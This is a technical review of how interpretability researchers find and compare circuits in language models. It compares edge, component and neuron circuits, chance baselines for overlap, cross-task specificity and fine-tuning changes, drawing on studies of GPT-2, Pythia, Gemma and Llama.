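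Mueller and colleagues doubt that this measure reliably detects missing parts, because ablating only some of the relevant parts can easily destroy a model's performance. For example, if a model computes y = a · max(b, c), the circuit {a, b} gets a perfect score on both measures even though it leaves out c, because ablating a is enough to bring y to 0. The stricter test from the indirect object work, which removes the same units from the circuit and from the full model, would catch the mistake, because removing b changes the circuit's output to 0 but leaves the model's at 1. However, the number of possible sets to remove doubles with every unit in the circuit, so researchers can try only some of them.

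The same limitation applies to the 75 copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues. Ablating each circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. This shows that each circuit contains something essential, but not that it contains everything relevant.

### Edges, components and neurons on one scale

"Five percent of the model" can refer to very different amounts, depending on whether components or edges are counted. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges: three to each of the 132 later heads, one to each of the 12 MLP blocks and one to the output. A head in the last layer has only two. Each head is 0.64% of the model's 156 components, but the first-layer head has 1.26% of the edges and the last-layer head has 0.006%. Keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing edges, so a circuit's share of the components is a poor measure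 of its share of the edges.

Mueller and colleagues put circuits of different grain on one axis with a weighted edge count:

size = Σ (kept output coordinates of u / all output coordinates of u), over all edges u → v in the circuit

They then divide by the number of possible edges. A whole component counts as all of its outgoing edges. One output coordinate, which they call a neuron, counts as a fraction of each of those edges (1/768 in GPT-2 small).

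For the first-layer head, the earlier table has 768 rows, one per coordinate, and 409 columns, one per reader. An edge covers one column of 768 cells, and a coordinate covers one row of 409 cells. Under this rule, MIB's size is the number of cells kept divided by 768, so the edge counts as 1 and the coordinate as about 0.53.

A shared axis still doesn't give every method the same freedom. MIB's smallest circuits can have up to 0.1% of the model's edges, which is 32 in GPT-2 small. Such a circuit can include 32 edges from anywhere in the model or about 60 coordinates of the first-layer head, but not the whole head. Several of the smallest circuits would be empty if they could include only whole components, so Mueller and colleagues always apply node attribution to single coordinates. Because nodes use up so many edges, a node circuit can score poorly even if the method chose the right nodes.

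MIB's baselines don't include MLP neurons. If its rule were extended to them, the neurons in some circuits would add almost nothing to the edge count. For example, the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b has 18 MLP neurons and one head. Each MLP block in that model has 8,192 neurons and at most 136 outgoing edges, so the 18 neurons together would count as less than a third of an edge, while the head alone could count as up to 136 edges.

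Arora and colleagues avoid converting between neurons and edges by plotting faithfulness and completeness against the number of nodes. With relevance patching, about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reach nearly perfect values on both for subject–verb agreement. To compare that result with an edge circuit of, say, 1% of the model, someone would first have to decide how many edges count as equivalent to one neuron.

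### Testing senders or testing edges

A test can also remove the difference between an edge circuit and a node circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish two ways to evaluate a set of edges. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry clean values. In source-level evaluation, selecting one edge from a component makes all of that component's outgoing edges carry clean values, so the test in effect evaluates a list of sending components. For example, a first-layer head in Pythia-1.4b has 392 outgoing edges, and selecting one of them also keeps the other 391.

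They compared the two on the core of their copying circuits, the edges that ACDC selected in all five sets of inputs. When only these edges carried clean values, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the five Pythia models. When all outgoing edges of the same senders carried clean values, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. Accuracy rose least in Pythia-70m, by 22 percentage points, and most in Pythia-1.4b, by 85 points.

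The 85 points apply only to the core, although the paper's summary of its findings presents them as inflation of circuit accuracy in general. The whole circuits in Pythia-1.4b had an average edge-level accuracy of 0.88 on the kind of input used to find them, so source-level evaluation could have added at most 12 points there. It can raise the core's accuracy much more because the core lacks many of the circuit's edges but includes many of its senders, and source-level evaluation restores the missing edges. The core also makes up a smaller share of the circuit in the larger models. On average, 74% of a circuit's edges appear in all five conditions in Pythia-70m, compared with 27% in Pythia-1.4b.

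The experiment therefore shows that source-level evaluation can make a fragment look like a complete circuit. It could even make a random selection of edges look better than it is. ACDC's circuits in Pythia-1.4b contain 2.8% of the edges on average. A random 2.8% of the edges would have an over 99% chance of including at least one of the 188 outgoing edges of a given head in the thirteenth layer, so source-level evaluation would keep practically every component in the first half of the model.

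Researchers usually test neuron circuits only at the equivalent of the source level. Arora and colleagues, for instance, ablate the neurons outside the circuit and leave all connections between the chosen neurons intact. Comparing the resulting score with an edge-level score is unfair to the edge circuit, which also has to get the connections right. A fairer comparison would reduce the edge circuit to a list of senders, test the senders and the neurons in the same way by ablating everything else, and report the edge-level score separately. The difference between the edge circuit's two scores then shows how much the sender list's score depends on the unselected edges.

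### One circuit, many scores

The indirect object circuit specifies connections between heads, but its published score comes from ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit scored higher, even though this method removes more of the model. The median was well over 100% when they also respected the token positions in the circuit. Ablating heads probably leaves in some connections that work against the right answer, while ablating edges removes them. Removing these connections can raise the logit difference above the full model's, whereas accuracy, the metric in the copying experiment, can't exceed 100%.

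Other changes to the test also affected the circuit's score.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Higher |
| Use activations from corrupted prompts instead of averages | Lower (not statistically significant for edges) |
| Ignore the token positions in the circuit | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Test only prompts that name the repeated person first | Higher than for the other order |

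Miller and colleagues compared the methods in seven earlier works and found that no two used the same procedure. They recommend testing edge circuits by ablating edges, and testing at particular token positions if the circuit specifies them. For most other choices they see no single correct answer, because the ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. For example, when the model has to predict a name, replacing activations with zeros removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to supply it. Replacing them with averages over similar prompts preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose the right name.

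The same is true when researchers know a model's algorithm in advance. ACDC did poorly on two compiled transformers when it used corrupted prompts, and Miller and colleagues explain why. One of the transformers calculates the share of characters so far that are *x*. It has an edge from the input to an attention head that carries only information about token positions. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge is part of the correct circuit under that method. A corrupted prompt has the same positions, so the edge is not needed when its values are replaced with those from the corrupted prompt. The earlier comparison judged searches that used corrupted prompts against the correct circuit for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both the search and the correct circuit, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

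MIB shows a similar effect in GPT-2 small. It tests indirect object circuits with corrupted prompts. Circuits that EAP finds using corrupted prompts have a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for those it finds using averages.

### Overlap, recall and cross-task faithfulness

The measures so far compare a circuit with the full model. To compare two circuits A and B with each other, Hanna and colleagues use three measures. The first two count shared units:

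overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
recall of B by A = |A ∩ B| / |B|

Suppose circuit A has 1,000 edges and circuit B has 100, all of which are also in A. Circuits C and D have 100 edges each and share 18.

| Pair | Overlap | Share of the first found in the second | Share of the second found in the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| C and D | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A and B overlap almost exactly as much as C and D do, but B is entirely contained in A, while C and D mostly differ. Recall distinguishes the two cases, although a large circuit can have high recall just because it contains many edges.

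Overlap can't exceed the size of the smaller circuit divided by the size of the larger one. Because Hanna and colleagues fix faithfulness at 0.85, their circuits vary in size, from an average of 0.71% of the edges for subject–verb agreement to 3.00% for a task about the colours of objects. Two circuits of those sizes can't have an overlap above 0.24. Fixing the size instead would remove this limit, but one circuit might then perform its task well and the other badly.

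The third measure, cross-task faithfulness, is the normalised faithfulness of A on B's task. It can be high when the circuits share no edges, or low when they share most of them. In y = max(b, c), the circuits {b} and {c} have no units in common, yet each performs the other's task perfectly. Conversely, suppose two tasks each use a chain of ten edges and share nine of them. The overlap is 9/11, or 0.82, but neither circuit can do the other's task if the edge it lacks is essential.

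Size affects this measure as well. A larger circuit is more likely to contain what another task needs, and a good score may come from parts that almost every task needs. One way to check is to run random circuits of the same size on the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each circuit found by ACDC with 100 random circuits of the same size on its own task, and the ACDC circuit did better every time.

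### How much overlap to expect by chance

Overlap also needs a baseline, because two random circuits will share some units. Suppose a graph has N units and two circuits select their units independently at random, with densities p and q. A unit is in both circuits with probability pq, and in at least one with probability p + q − pq. We can therefore expect about Npq shared units out of N(p + q − pq) in total, which gives

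chance overlap ≈ pq / (p + q − pq)

When the densities are equal, this becomes p / (2 − p). The table applies it to two invented circuits in GPT-2 small, described once by their components and once by their edges.

| | Components | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the graph | 156 | 32,491 |
| Units in each circuit | 94 (60%) | 650 (2%) |
| Shared units expected by chance | 57 | 13 |
| Shared units in the example | 58 | 130 |
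| Overlap expected by chance | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Overlap in the example | 0.45 | 0.11 |

The component overlap of 0.45 is about what two random selections would produce, while the edge overlap of 0.11 is eleven times the chance level. Comparing the two numbers without accounting for chance would wrongly suggest that the circuits share components but use different connections.

Dividing by the chance level has two limits. Overlap can't exceed 1, so the components in this example could never reach more than 2.3 times their chance level, even if the circuits were identical. The formula also assumes that every unit is equally likely to be chosen, but two edge circuits that use the same components will tend to share edges for that reason alone. If both circuits in the example drew their 650 edges from the same 6,500, each would contain 10% of that set, and the chance overlap would be 0.05. The observed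 0.11 would then be about twice chance. This second baseline is better for testing whether the circuits share more edges than expected from their shared components.

### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison of an edge circuit with a neuron circuit needs the same

- model and task, with a clear definition of "neuron" and one rule for counting token positions
- clean and corrupted prompts
- replacement values, both for finding the circuits and for testing them
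- performance metric and order of averaging
- kind of test, with senders compared with senders and edges with edges
- size on a stated scale or the same faithfulness, with the other reported
- type of random baseline, calculated separately for each circuit's units and density

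## Do connections and neurons agree about which tasks share machinery?

Edge circuits and neuron circuits both suggest that a language model uses mostly different parts for unrelated tasks. Circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks often suggest that it uses mostly the same parts. None of the studies below compares edge circuits with circuits of MLP neurons on the same models and tasks, so some differences in their results may come from the choice of units, models and selection rules.

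### Two tasks with most of their heads in common

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares indirect object identification with a task called Colored Objects. A Colored Objects prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Both tasks require the model to pick one of several words in the prompt and copy it, although they look unrelated.

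The study used path patching between attention heads in GPT-2 Medium and kept the 2% of heads with the largest effects at each stage of the search. The two circuits contained 32 distinct heads in total, and 25 of these appeared in both, an overlap (intersection over union) of 0.78. Two random circuits of the same sizes would have an overlap of about 0.04, since GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads.

Of the seven remaining heads, three S-inhibition heads and a negative name mover appear only in the indirect object circuit, and three "content gatherer" heads appear only in the Colored Objects circuit. Like the S-inhibition heads, the content gatherers send their output to the queries of the mover heads, but they steer the movers towards the right colour instead of away from a wrong name. When the researchers stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%,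 close to a random guess among three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers had no effect. The tasks look almost identical in a list of heads, but the connections show that they differ in the step that selects the word to copy.

The S-inhibition heads are also active on Colored Objects prompts, but they spread their signal over all the colours, which doesn't help. When the researchers adjusted four heads to act as they do in the indirect object task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the indirect object circuit. The connection from the S-inhibition heads to the movers therefore works in both tasks, though the model uses it well in only one.

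Li and Subramani object that a shared component may not reflect a shared algorithm, because some components are necessary for every task. The objection is weaker here than elsewhere because these circuits contain no MLP blocks, which are the parts that unrelated tasks share most, and because the repair experiment also tests how the shared heads interact. Merullo and colleagues also note that the Greater-Than circuit shares practically no heads with the indirect object circuit, though that comparison is in GPT-2 small.

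A model can also reuse the same heads without reusing all the same connections. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites Nainani and colleagues (2024), who varied the indirect object prompts and found that the model reused the circuit with additional input edges. It also cautions that its own two tasks both end in a yes or no, so they may share the parts that produce the answer but not the parts that weigh the evidence. A similar caution applies to the mover heads, because they perform the last step of both tasks.

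### Ten tasks, compared by their edges

Hanna and colleagues wanted to know whether language models separate grammar from reasoning and knowledge, as some neuroscientists believe the human brain does. They chose five "formal" tasks, which concern the form of language:

- subject–verb agreement
- gendered pronouns (*Maria said that* should continue with *she*)
- negative polarity items, words such as *ever* that need a negation or something similar earlier in the sentence
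- hypernymy (*Roses are a type of* should continue with *flower*)
- the wug test, which asks for the singular or plural of an invented noun

The five "functional" tasks were indirect object identification, Colored Objects, Greater-Than, naming a country's capital, and entity tracking, where the model must recall which object is in which box. The researchers also included the reverse of the capital task. For each task, they searched for a circuit in Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B. They ranked edges with EAP-IG and kept the smallest set that reached a faithfulness of 0.85.

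| Pairs of tasks | Edge overlap |
|---|---|
| All pairs (median) | 0.11 |
| Two formal tasks (median) | 0.15 |
| Two functional tasks (median) | 0.11 |
| One formal and one functional task (median) | 0.11 |
| Indirect object, Colored Objects and entity tracking (average) | 0.27 |
| Country to capital and capital to country | 0.43 |

These overlaps are low but above chance. The circuits contain 0.71% to 3.00% of the edges on average, and two random circuits that each contained 3% of the edges would have an overlap of only 0.015. The formal tasks overlap with each other hardly more than with the functional tasks, so they do not form a single region.

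The edge overlap of 0.27 for the group that includes indirect object identification and Colored Objects is much lower than the 78% head overlap that Merullo and colleagues found, partly because an edge can belong to both circuits only if both its ends do. Edges therefore overlap less than components even when nothing else differs. If each of the two GPT-2 Medium circuits had an edge between every pair of its heads, the same heads would give an edge overlap of about 0.62. The remaining difference could come from the models, the search method, the inclusion of MLP blocks or a real difference in wiring.

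Overlap also depends on which corrupted prompts are used. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by their patterns of edge overlap, subject–verb agreement and the wug test fell in the same small cluster. The corrupted prompts for both tasks change a singular to a plural or the reverse. Patching would therefore detect the signal for number in both tasks and miss, for example, the copying of the invented noun. Different corrupted prompts might have placed the wug test closer to the copying tasks.

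To test whether the formal and functional tasks overlap just because both use English, Hanna and colleagues added two tasks that use no English: simple sums such as *25 + 3 =* (in Llama-3 8B only) and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with those for the formal tasks, so shared language is probably not the main reason. The circuit for sums did not overlap much with the one for Greater-Than, although both tasks involve numbers.

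### The MLP backbone

Hanna and colleagues found that almost all the edges shared by every task's circuit connect one MLP block to another. Every circuit also included every MLP block in the model. The shared edges run through the full depth of the model, so they aren't just an early stage that prepares the words for later processing. The researchers call them an "MLP backbone" but do not establish what it does.

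They report that excluding the backbone cut every circuit to half its size or less, while the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. They must have excluded more than the strict intersection of all the circuits, perhaps all edges that begin or end at an MLP block. The intersection can't be larger than the smallest circuit, which has 0.71% of the edges on average. Removing it would therefore leave the Colored Objects circuit with at least 2.29% of the edges out of its original 3.00%, which is more than half.

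Removing the set, whatever it was, reduced the shared edges and the total edges by similar proportions. This counts against their conclusion that the backbone drives most of the overlap. If it did, the overlap should have fallen much further.

The backbone matters most when we compare circuits by their components alone. Two edge circuits can both include an MLP block but use entirely different connections to and from it, and we would still count the block as shared.

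### The same tasks as components and coordinates

Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole components and with output coordinates, which they call neurons. The component circuits contained about 25% of the model on average. The coordinate circuits were closer in size to the component circuits than to the edge circuits.

They describe the overlaps between component circuits as similar to those between edge circuits: the same tasks group together, and most other pairs overlap little. But component circuits contain a larger share of the available units, so they overlap more by chance. Two random circuits that each contain 25% of the components would have an overlap of 0.14, roughly ten times the chance level for edges. A low overlap between components may therefore be no more than chance. The same is true of coordinates, whose overlaps were generally low. The tasks may use different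 information, or many of the selected coordinates may not matter individually.

The results were clearer for cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well one task's circuit performs another task. For edge circuits, the median score was 0.11 when both tasks were formal and 0.14 when both were functional. When one was formal and the other functional, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05, depending on which task the circuit came from. A circuit that preserves at least 85% of the performance on its own task thus usually preserves very little on another. Still, when the researchers clustered tasks by which circuits performed them best, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster.

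The grouping was stronger in component and coordinate circuits. Formal circuits did clearly better on other formal tasks than on functional tasks, and functional circuits also did better on other functional tasks. For example, the component circuits for agreement and negative polarity items did fairly well on each other's tasks, on the wug test and on gendered pronouns.

Hanna and colleagues don't explain why the grouping is cleaner at these levels, but the way they test circuits suggests a reason. An edge circuit can fail on another task because it lacks one essential connection, and when all scores are close to zero, groups are hard to distinguish. Component and coordinate circuits keep every connection between the selected units, so information can also take routes that the circuit's own task doesn't need. Their larger size also helps, but size alone would not explain why formal tasks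 score higher with each other's circuits, since some formal circuits are large and some functional ones are small.

One could test this explanation with a source-level evaluation of the edge circuits, which restores all the outgoing edges of their senders. If the grouping then became as clean as it is for components, missing connections would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the difference would come from which components the two searches choose.

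Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that cross-task faithfulness has a weakness too, because a circuit can score well on another task partly by leaving out units that work against the right answer. They tested only one faithfulness threshold, and a different one might change the groups.

### What breaks when one task's circuit is removed

Li and Subramani instead tested whether removing a task's circuit harms that task more than others, as it should if the circuit is specific to that task. They studied six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object (CopyColors), and the easy and hard sets of a science exam (ARC). They used five models of up to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

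They scored whole components and, separately, MLP neurons, using both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. A task's circuit consists of the units selected for at least half of its prompts. *Reuse* is the average share of a prompt's selected units that belong to the task's circuit. The *specificity gap* is the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

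| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | MLP neurons, EAP-IG | MLP neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, activations set to zero | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, activations set to averages | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

Whole components recur across prompts but are hardly specific to a task, while MLP neurons are task-specific but rarely recur. Li and Subramani conclude that components are too coarse to isolate what a task needs and that neurons are too fine to describe the task in general.

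The result for components partly follows from how few MLP blocks a model has. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. A 10% selection contains 24 components, and nearly all of those that EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, whatever the tasks. Two task circuits in this model shared about 20 components, and each had only two to four that the other lacked. Ablating either circuit removes most of the model's MLP blocks, which would ruin performance on almost any task. The absence of a gap in this model is therefore weak evidence that the tasks share a mechanism.

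It also complicates the check for general damage. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of components from outside it, which is supposed to contain the same number of heads and MLP blocks. When a circuit contains over 20 of the 26 MLP blocks, no such set exists. The comparison set must then do less damage for reasons unrelated to the task.

The other models are less extreme. In Llama 3.2 3B, two circuits typically shared around 30 components, and each had 20 to 35 that the other lacked. All six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text. Another attends to whichever words matter for the task, such as the digits in addition or the names in indirect object identification. The specificity gap was close to zero in this model too, at −0.6 points.

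Li and Subramani then tested whether the parts that two component circuits do not share are specific to one task. They tightened the rule so that a circuit contained only components selected for every prompt, and ablated the shared and unshared parts separately. For every task except addition, ablating the shared part did the most damage, and ablating the unshared part harmed other tasks about as much as its own. For addition, ablating the unshared part removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. So even at the level of whole components, at least one task has parts of its own.

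### Few neurons recur, but they matter

A reuse of 3.9% is small, but random selections would give almost zero, because hardly any neuron would be selected for half of 1,000 prompts. The few neurons that do recur have large effects. In Gemma 2 2B, a single prompt's selection contains about 24,000 neurons, while the circuit for the hard science questions has only about 173. Ablating any one of the science circuits or the CopyColors circuit removed 55% to 72% of the accuracy on that circuit's own task. Ablating another task's circuit removed 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these tasks and addition, on average.

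The circuits differ greatly in size, and the test doesn't correct for this. The CopyColors circuit in the same model has about 6,900 neurons, so part of the damage it does may come from its size. For the hard science questions, the other tasks' circuits are all larger than the task's own circuit but do less damage, which makes the evidence for specific neurons more convincing.

The large size of the selections may also explain some of the low reuse, but not all of it. If a task needed only a few hundred neurons, most of a selection of 24,000 would be marginal, and marginal neurons would vary between prompts. But reuse was still much lower for neurons than for components when Li and Subramani selected only 1%.

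Indirect object identification is an exception. Ablating its neuron circuit left the model's accuracy unchanged. One possible reason is that attention heads move most of the information about the names, as earlier work found in GPT-2 small. Another possible reason is that a rule that keeps only recurring neurons discards the ones that matter for a particular name. Li and Subramani found evidence for this second explanation when they replaced neurons with features.

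Features are directions in activation space. Researchers usually find them by training a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs an activation from a small number of directions in a large dictionary. Li and Subramani used published autoencoders for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, with 425,984 features in total. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across indirect object prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating the features selected for each prompt lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, to less than a hundred-thousandth of its previous probability. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence pattern, while the features that pick out the name differ between prompts.

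Otherwise features behaved much like neurons.

| Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG | Components | MLP neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reuse | 91–100% on every task | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Specificity gap, as a share of baseline accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average units in a task's circuit | about 24 | 2,242 | 226 |

Most of the difference in reuse between neurons and features comes from addition, where reuse is 4% for neurons and 41% for features. Feature circuits are also about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, but the selection rule would produce roughly that difference anyway. Li and Subramani selected 10% of all neurons, but only 10% of the features whose activity differed between the clean and corrupted prompts. That comes to roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features per prompt, compared with 24,000 neurons. It is still notable that so few features do as much damage as the neurons.

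High reuse doesn't show that a circuit captures how a model performs a task, because components can recur across tasks before the model can do them. Li and Subramani followed one model, OLMo-2 1B, through its training on about 4 trillion tokens. Component reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, before the model could do most of the tasks. When only components selected for at least 95% of prompts are counted, reuse was 44–67% in that period and later fell to at most 26% until the final phase of training.

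### Component circuits do not test the choice of edges

Although EAP-IG has "edge" in its name, Li and Subramani use it to score components, and the edges in their circuits come with the selected components. Their results therefore do not compare edge circuits with neuron circuits, or show how specific a circuit would be if the search selected edges.

Hanna and colleagues' findings suggest that corrupting only the edges in one task's circuit could be much more specific than ablating an MLP block. All their edge circuits contained the same MLP blocks, yet the median pair of tasks had an edge overlap of only 0.11. Ablating an MLP block also cuts the connections that other tasks rely on, whereas corrupting one task's edges would leave those connections intact.

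Cross-task faithfulness doesn't answer this question either, because it tests whether the agreement circuit, for example, is sufficient for Greater-Than, while ablation tests whether it is necessary. If two tasks both need the MLP backbone but each also needs a few heads that the other doesn't, neither circuit will be sufficient for the other task, but removing either will harm both. Comparing edges with neurons directly would require corrupting the edges in each task's circuit, measuring the damage to all the tasks, and doing the same with MLP neurons in the same models.

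### Does fine-tuning change the edges more than the nodes?

The same question arises when one model changes over time. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem that it initially did badly on. Its accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for instance, rose from 18.3% to about 80%. They extracted a circuit at each of several checkpoints by keeping the 5% of edges with the highest EAP-IG scores.

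To measure change, they counted the nodes or edges that entered or left the circuit between consecutive checkpoints, divided by the number in the initial circuit, and averaged over the checkpoints. On three tasks where they compared these rates, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes the connections. Earlier studies, which used tasks the model could already do, had found that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits and adds a few components.

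However, edges would change about twice as fast as nodes even if the connections among the remaining nodes stayed the same. If a circuit has 100 nodes with an edge between every pair, removing 10 nodes removes 10% of the nodes but 19% of the edges, because each removed node's edges are removed too. Real circuits are sparser, and the removed nodes probably have fewer edges than average, so the expected ratio may be lower than two.

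The definition of a node circuit also makes it more stable. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, and most nodes have several edges in a circuit that keeps 5% of all edges. Small errors in the scores can therefore move many edges across the cutoff without removing any nodes. A better test of rewiring would measure changes only in the edges between nodes that belong to the circuit both before and after training. It would then compare those changes with the differences between two circuits extracted from the same checkpoint with different prompts.

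Wang and colleagues argue that the edge changes are meaningful because they can guide fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices while keeping the original weights fixed, and gave larger matrices to the five layers whose edges had changed most. On the addition and subtraction task, this raised accuracy to 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. So the edge changes help locate layers worth training. But the comparison doesn't include layers chosen by changes in their nodes, so it doesn't show that edges are better than nodes for choosing layers.

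They also counted how many of the highest-scoring edges two tasks share.

| Number of top edges compared | Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | Addition/subtraction and number sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 42 |
| 500 | 187 | 156 |
| 1,000 | 357 | 286 |

When the scores are converted to overlap, the first pair's falls from 0.34 at 100 edges to 0.22 at 1,000, and the second pair's from 0.27 to 0.17. These values are in the same range as the 0.27 that Hanna and colleagues found for their related tasks. The drop also shows that overlap depends on how many edges the analyst includes, because related tasks share a larger fraction of their strongest edges than of their weaker ones.

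### Grain, the meaning of "neuron" and the scoring method

The contrast between components and MLP neurons in Li and Subramani's work comes mainly from the size of the unit analyzed. They kept the models, prompts and scoring methods the same and changed only the unit, and the contrast appeared with both scoring methods and both kinds of ablation.

How finely each study divided the model into components, together with circuit size, probably also explains why Li and Subramani's component circuits overlapped so much more than Hanna and colleagues' did. Under EAP-IG, Li and Subramani's circuits had an average pairwise overlap of 0.56. In Llama-3 8B, one of Hanna and colleagues' models, only 32 of 1,056 components are MLP blocks, so two circuits with a quarter of the components each could share every MLP block and still have an overlap of 0.06. In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, any two circuits with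 24 MLP blocks each have an overlap of at least 0.85.

The two studies appear to disagree about circuit size because they use "neuron" to mean different things. Hanna and colleagues' "neuron" circuits consist of output coordinates and took up about as much of the model as component circuits did, while Li and Subramani's contain around 1% of the MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B. The sizes also measure different things, because Hanna and colleagues added units until the circuit could perform the task, whereas Li and Subramani fixed the selection at 10% and kept what recurred. Both studies found little overlap between tasks, but neither replicates the other, because chance alone would produce an overlap of about 0.14 between circuits with a quarter of the coordinates and only 0.005 between circuits with 1% of the neurons.

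The scoring method mostly affects which units end up in a circuit, so the particular heads or blocks named as a task's circuit depend partly on the method used. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. The larger specificity gap for components under RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was over 13 points. It stayed between −1.0 and 1.1 points in the Llama and Qwen models. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG selected almost only MLP blocks, while RelP selected many more heads.

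For MLP neurons, the overlap between the two methods was even lower, at 0.16, but the specificity gaps were nearly the same. Two largely different sets of neurons can each matter much more for one task than for the others, so a task can have more than one circuit specific to it.

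## Does different wiring mean a different mechanism?

Two searches on the same model and task can return circuits that share hardly any edges. An edge circuit is supposed to show how the model performs the task, so this difference needs explaining. The model may contain two mechanisms, the search may have created the difference, or the edges may describe a single mechanism in too much detail.

### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

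Chen and colleagues produced the most extreme example by searching GPT-2 small for circuits that avoid each other. The task was indirect object identification, where the model has to prefer *Mary* to the repeated name *John*. Their method learns a mask that gives each edge a probability of being kept, and it minimises

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises keeping many edges. The third penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task without it. The last term applies only after a first circuit has been found:

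L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ p_e, over all edges e in the earlier circuit

Here |E| is the number of edges in the graph and p_e is the probability of keeping edge e. A larger λ_o increases the penalty for reusing an edge.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

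The circuits share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On several grammar tasks and a Python documentation task, the same method found pairs of circuits with overlaps of 5% to 11% and accuracies above 91%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a task doesn't have a single mechanism, and that the alternative mechanisms are all active when the model runs normally.

The test counts an answer as correct if the right name is more probable than the wrong one, which is lenient because guessing scores 50%. But it is harsh in setting every edge outside the circuit to zero, so the circuit gets no input from the rest of the model. Chen and colleagues call a circuit that works under these conditions a "sheaf". Zeros put components into unusual states, so a circuit could pass the test with a computation that the full model doesn't perform.

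### Do the circuits differ more in their edges than in their nodes?

The two circuits have a node overlap of 64.2%. Chen and colleagues infer that the circuits differ mainly in how information flows between components, rather than in which components they use. However, larger selections overlap more by chance. The paper calls the edge overlap close to chance but doesn't give chance levels, so the chance levels below are calculated from its figures.

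| | Edges | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the graph in A and B | 3.6% and 4.0% | 67.7% and 73.0% |
| Overlap expected by chance | 1.9% | 54% |
| Measured overlap | 4.1% | 64.2% |
| Measured overlap divided by chance | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, and A and B share twice that many. Their node overlap is only slightly above chance. These numbers don't show that the circuits use the same components and wire them differently. The penalty also applies only to edges, so the search reduces edge overlap without directly reducing node overlap.

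Without the penalty, the search finds many of the same edges each time. The first two runs that differed only in their random starting points found circuits of 897 and 971 edges, with 292 in common, compared with about 27 expected by chance. All twenty runs of this kind shared 20 edges, and twenty runs with the penalty shared 11. Twenty random selections of this size would almost certainly share none.

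Chen and colleagues emphasise that the set of edges common to all runs shrinks as they add runs. But adding runs can never make that set grow, and with the penalty it stayed at 11 edges for the last five runs. Those 11 edges alone reached over 90% accuracy. This looks like the common core that Chen and colleagues argue against.

### The three-edge circuit

From these 11 edges, the researchers extracted a circuit of only three, which still scored 86.7%:

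input → first MLP block → value of head 10.7 → output

This circuit probably works differently from the full model. Head 10.7 receives no input through its query and key, so in GPT-2 its attention scores are equal at every position and it averages over the whole prompt. In the intact model, this head is a negative name mover, which attends mostly to *Mary* and lowers that name's logit. In the circuit, the average includes *John* twice and *Mary* once, so the head should lower *John* more and leave *Mary* with the higher logit. Chen and colleagues don't offer this explanation. It follows from the wiring and the head's known behaviour, but it needs a direct test.

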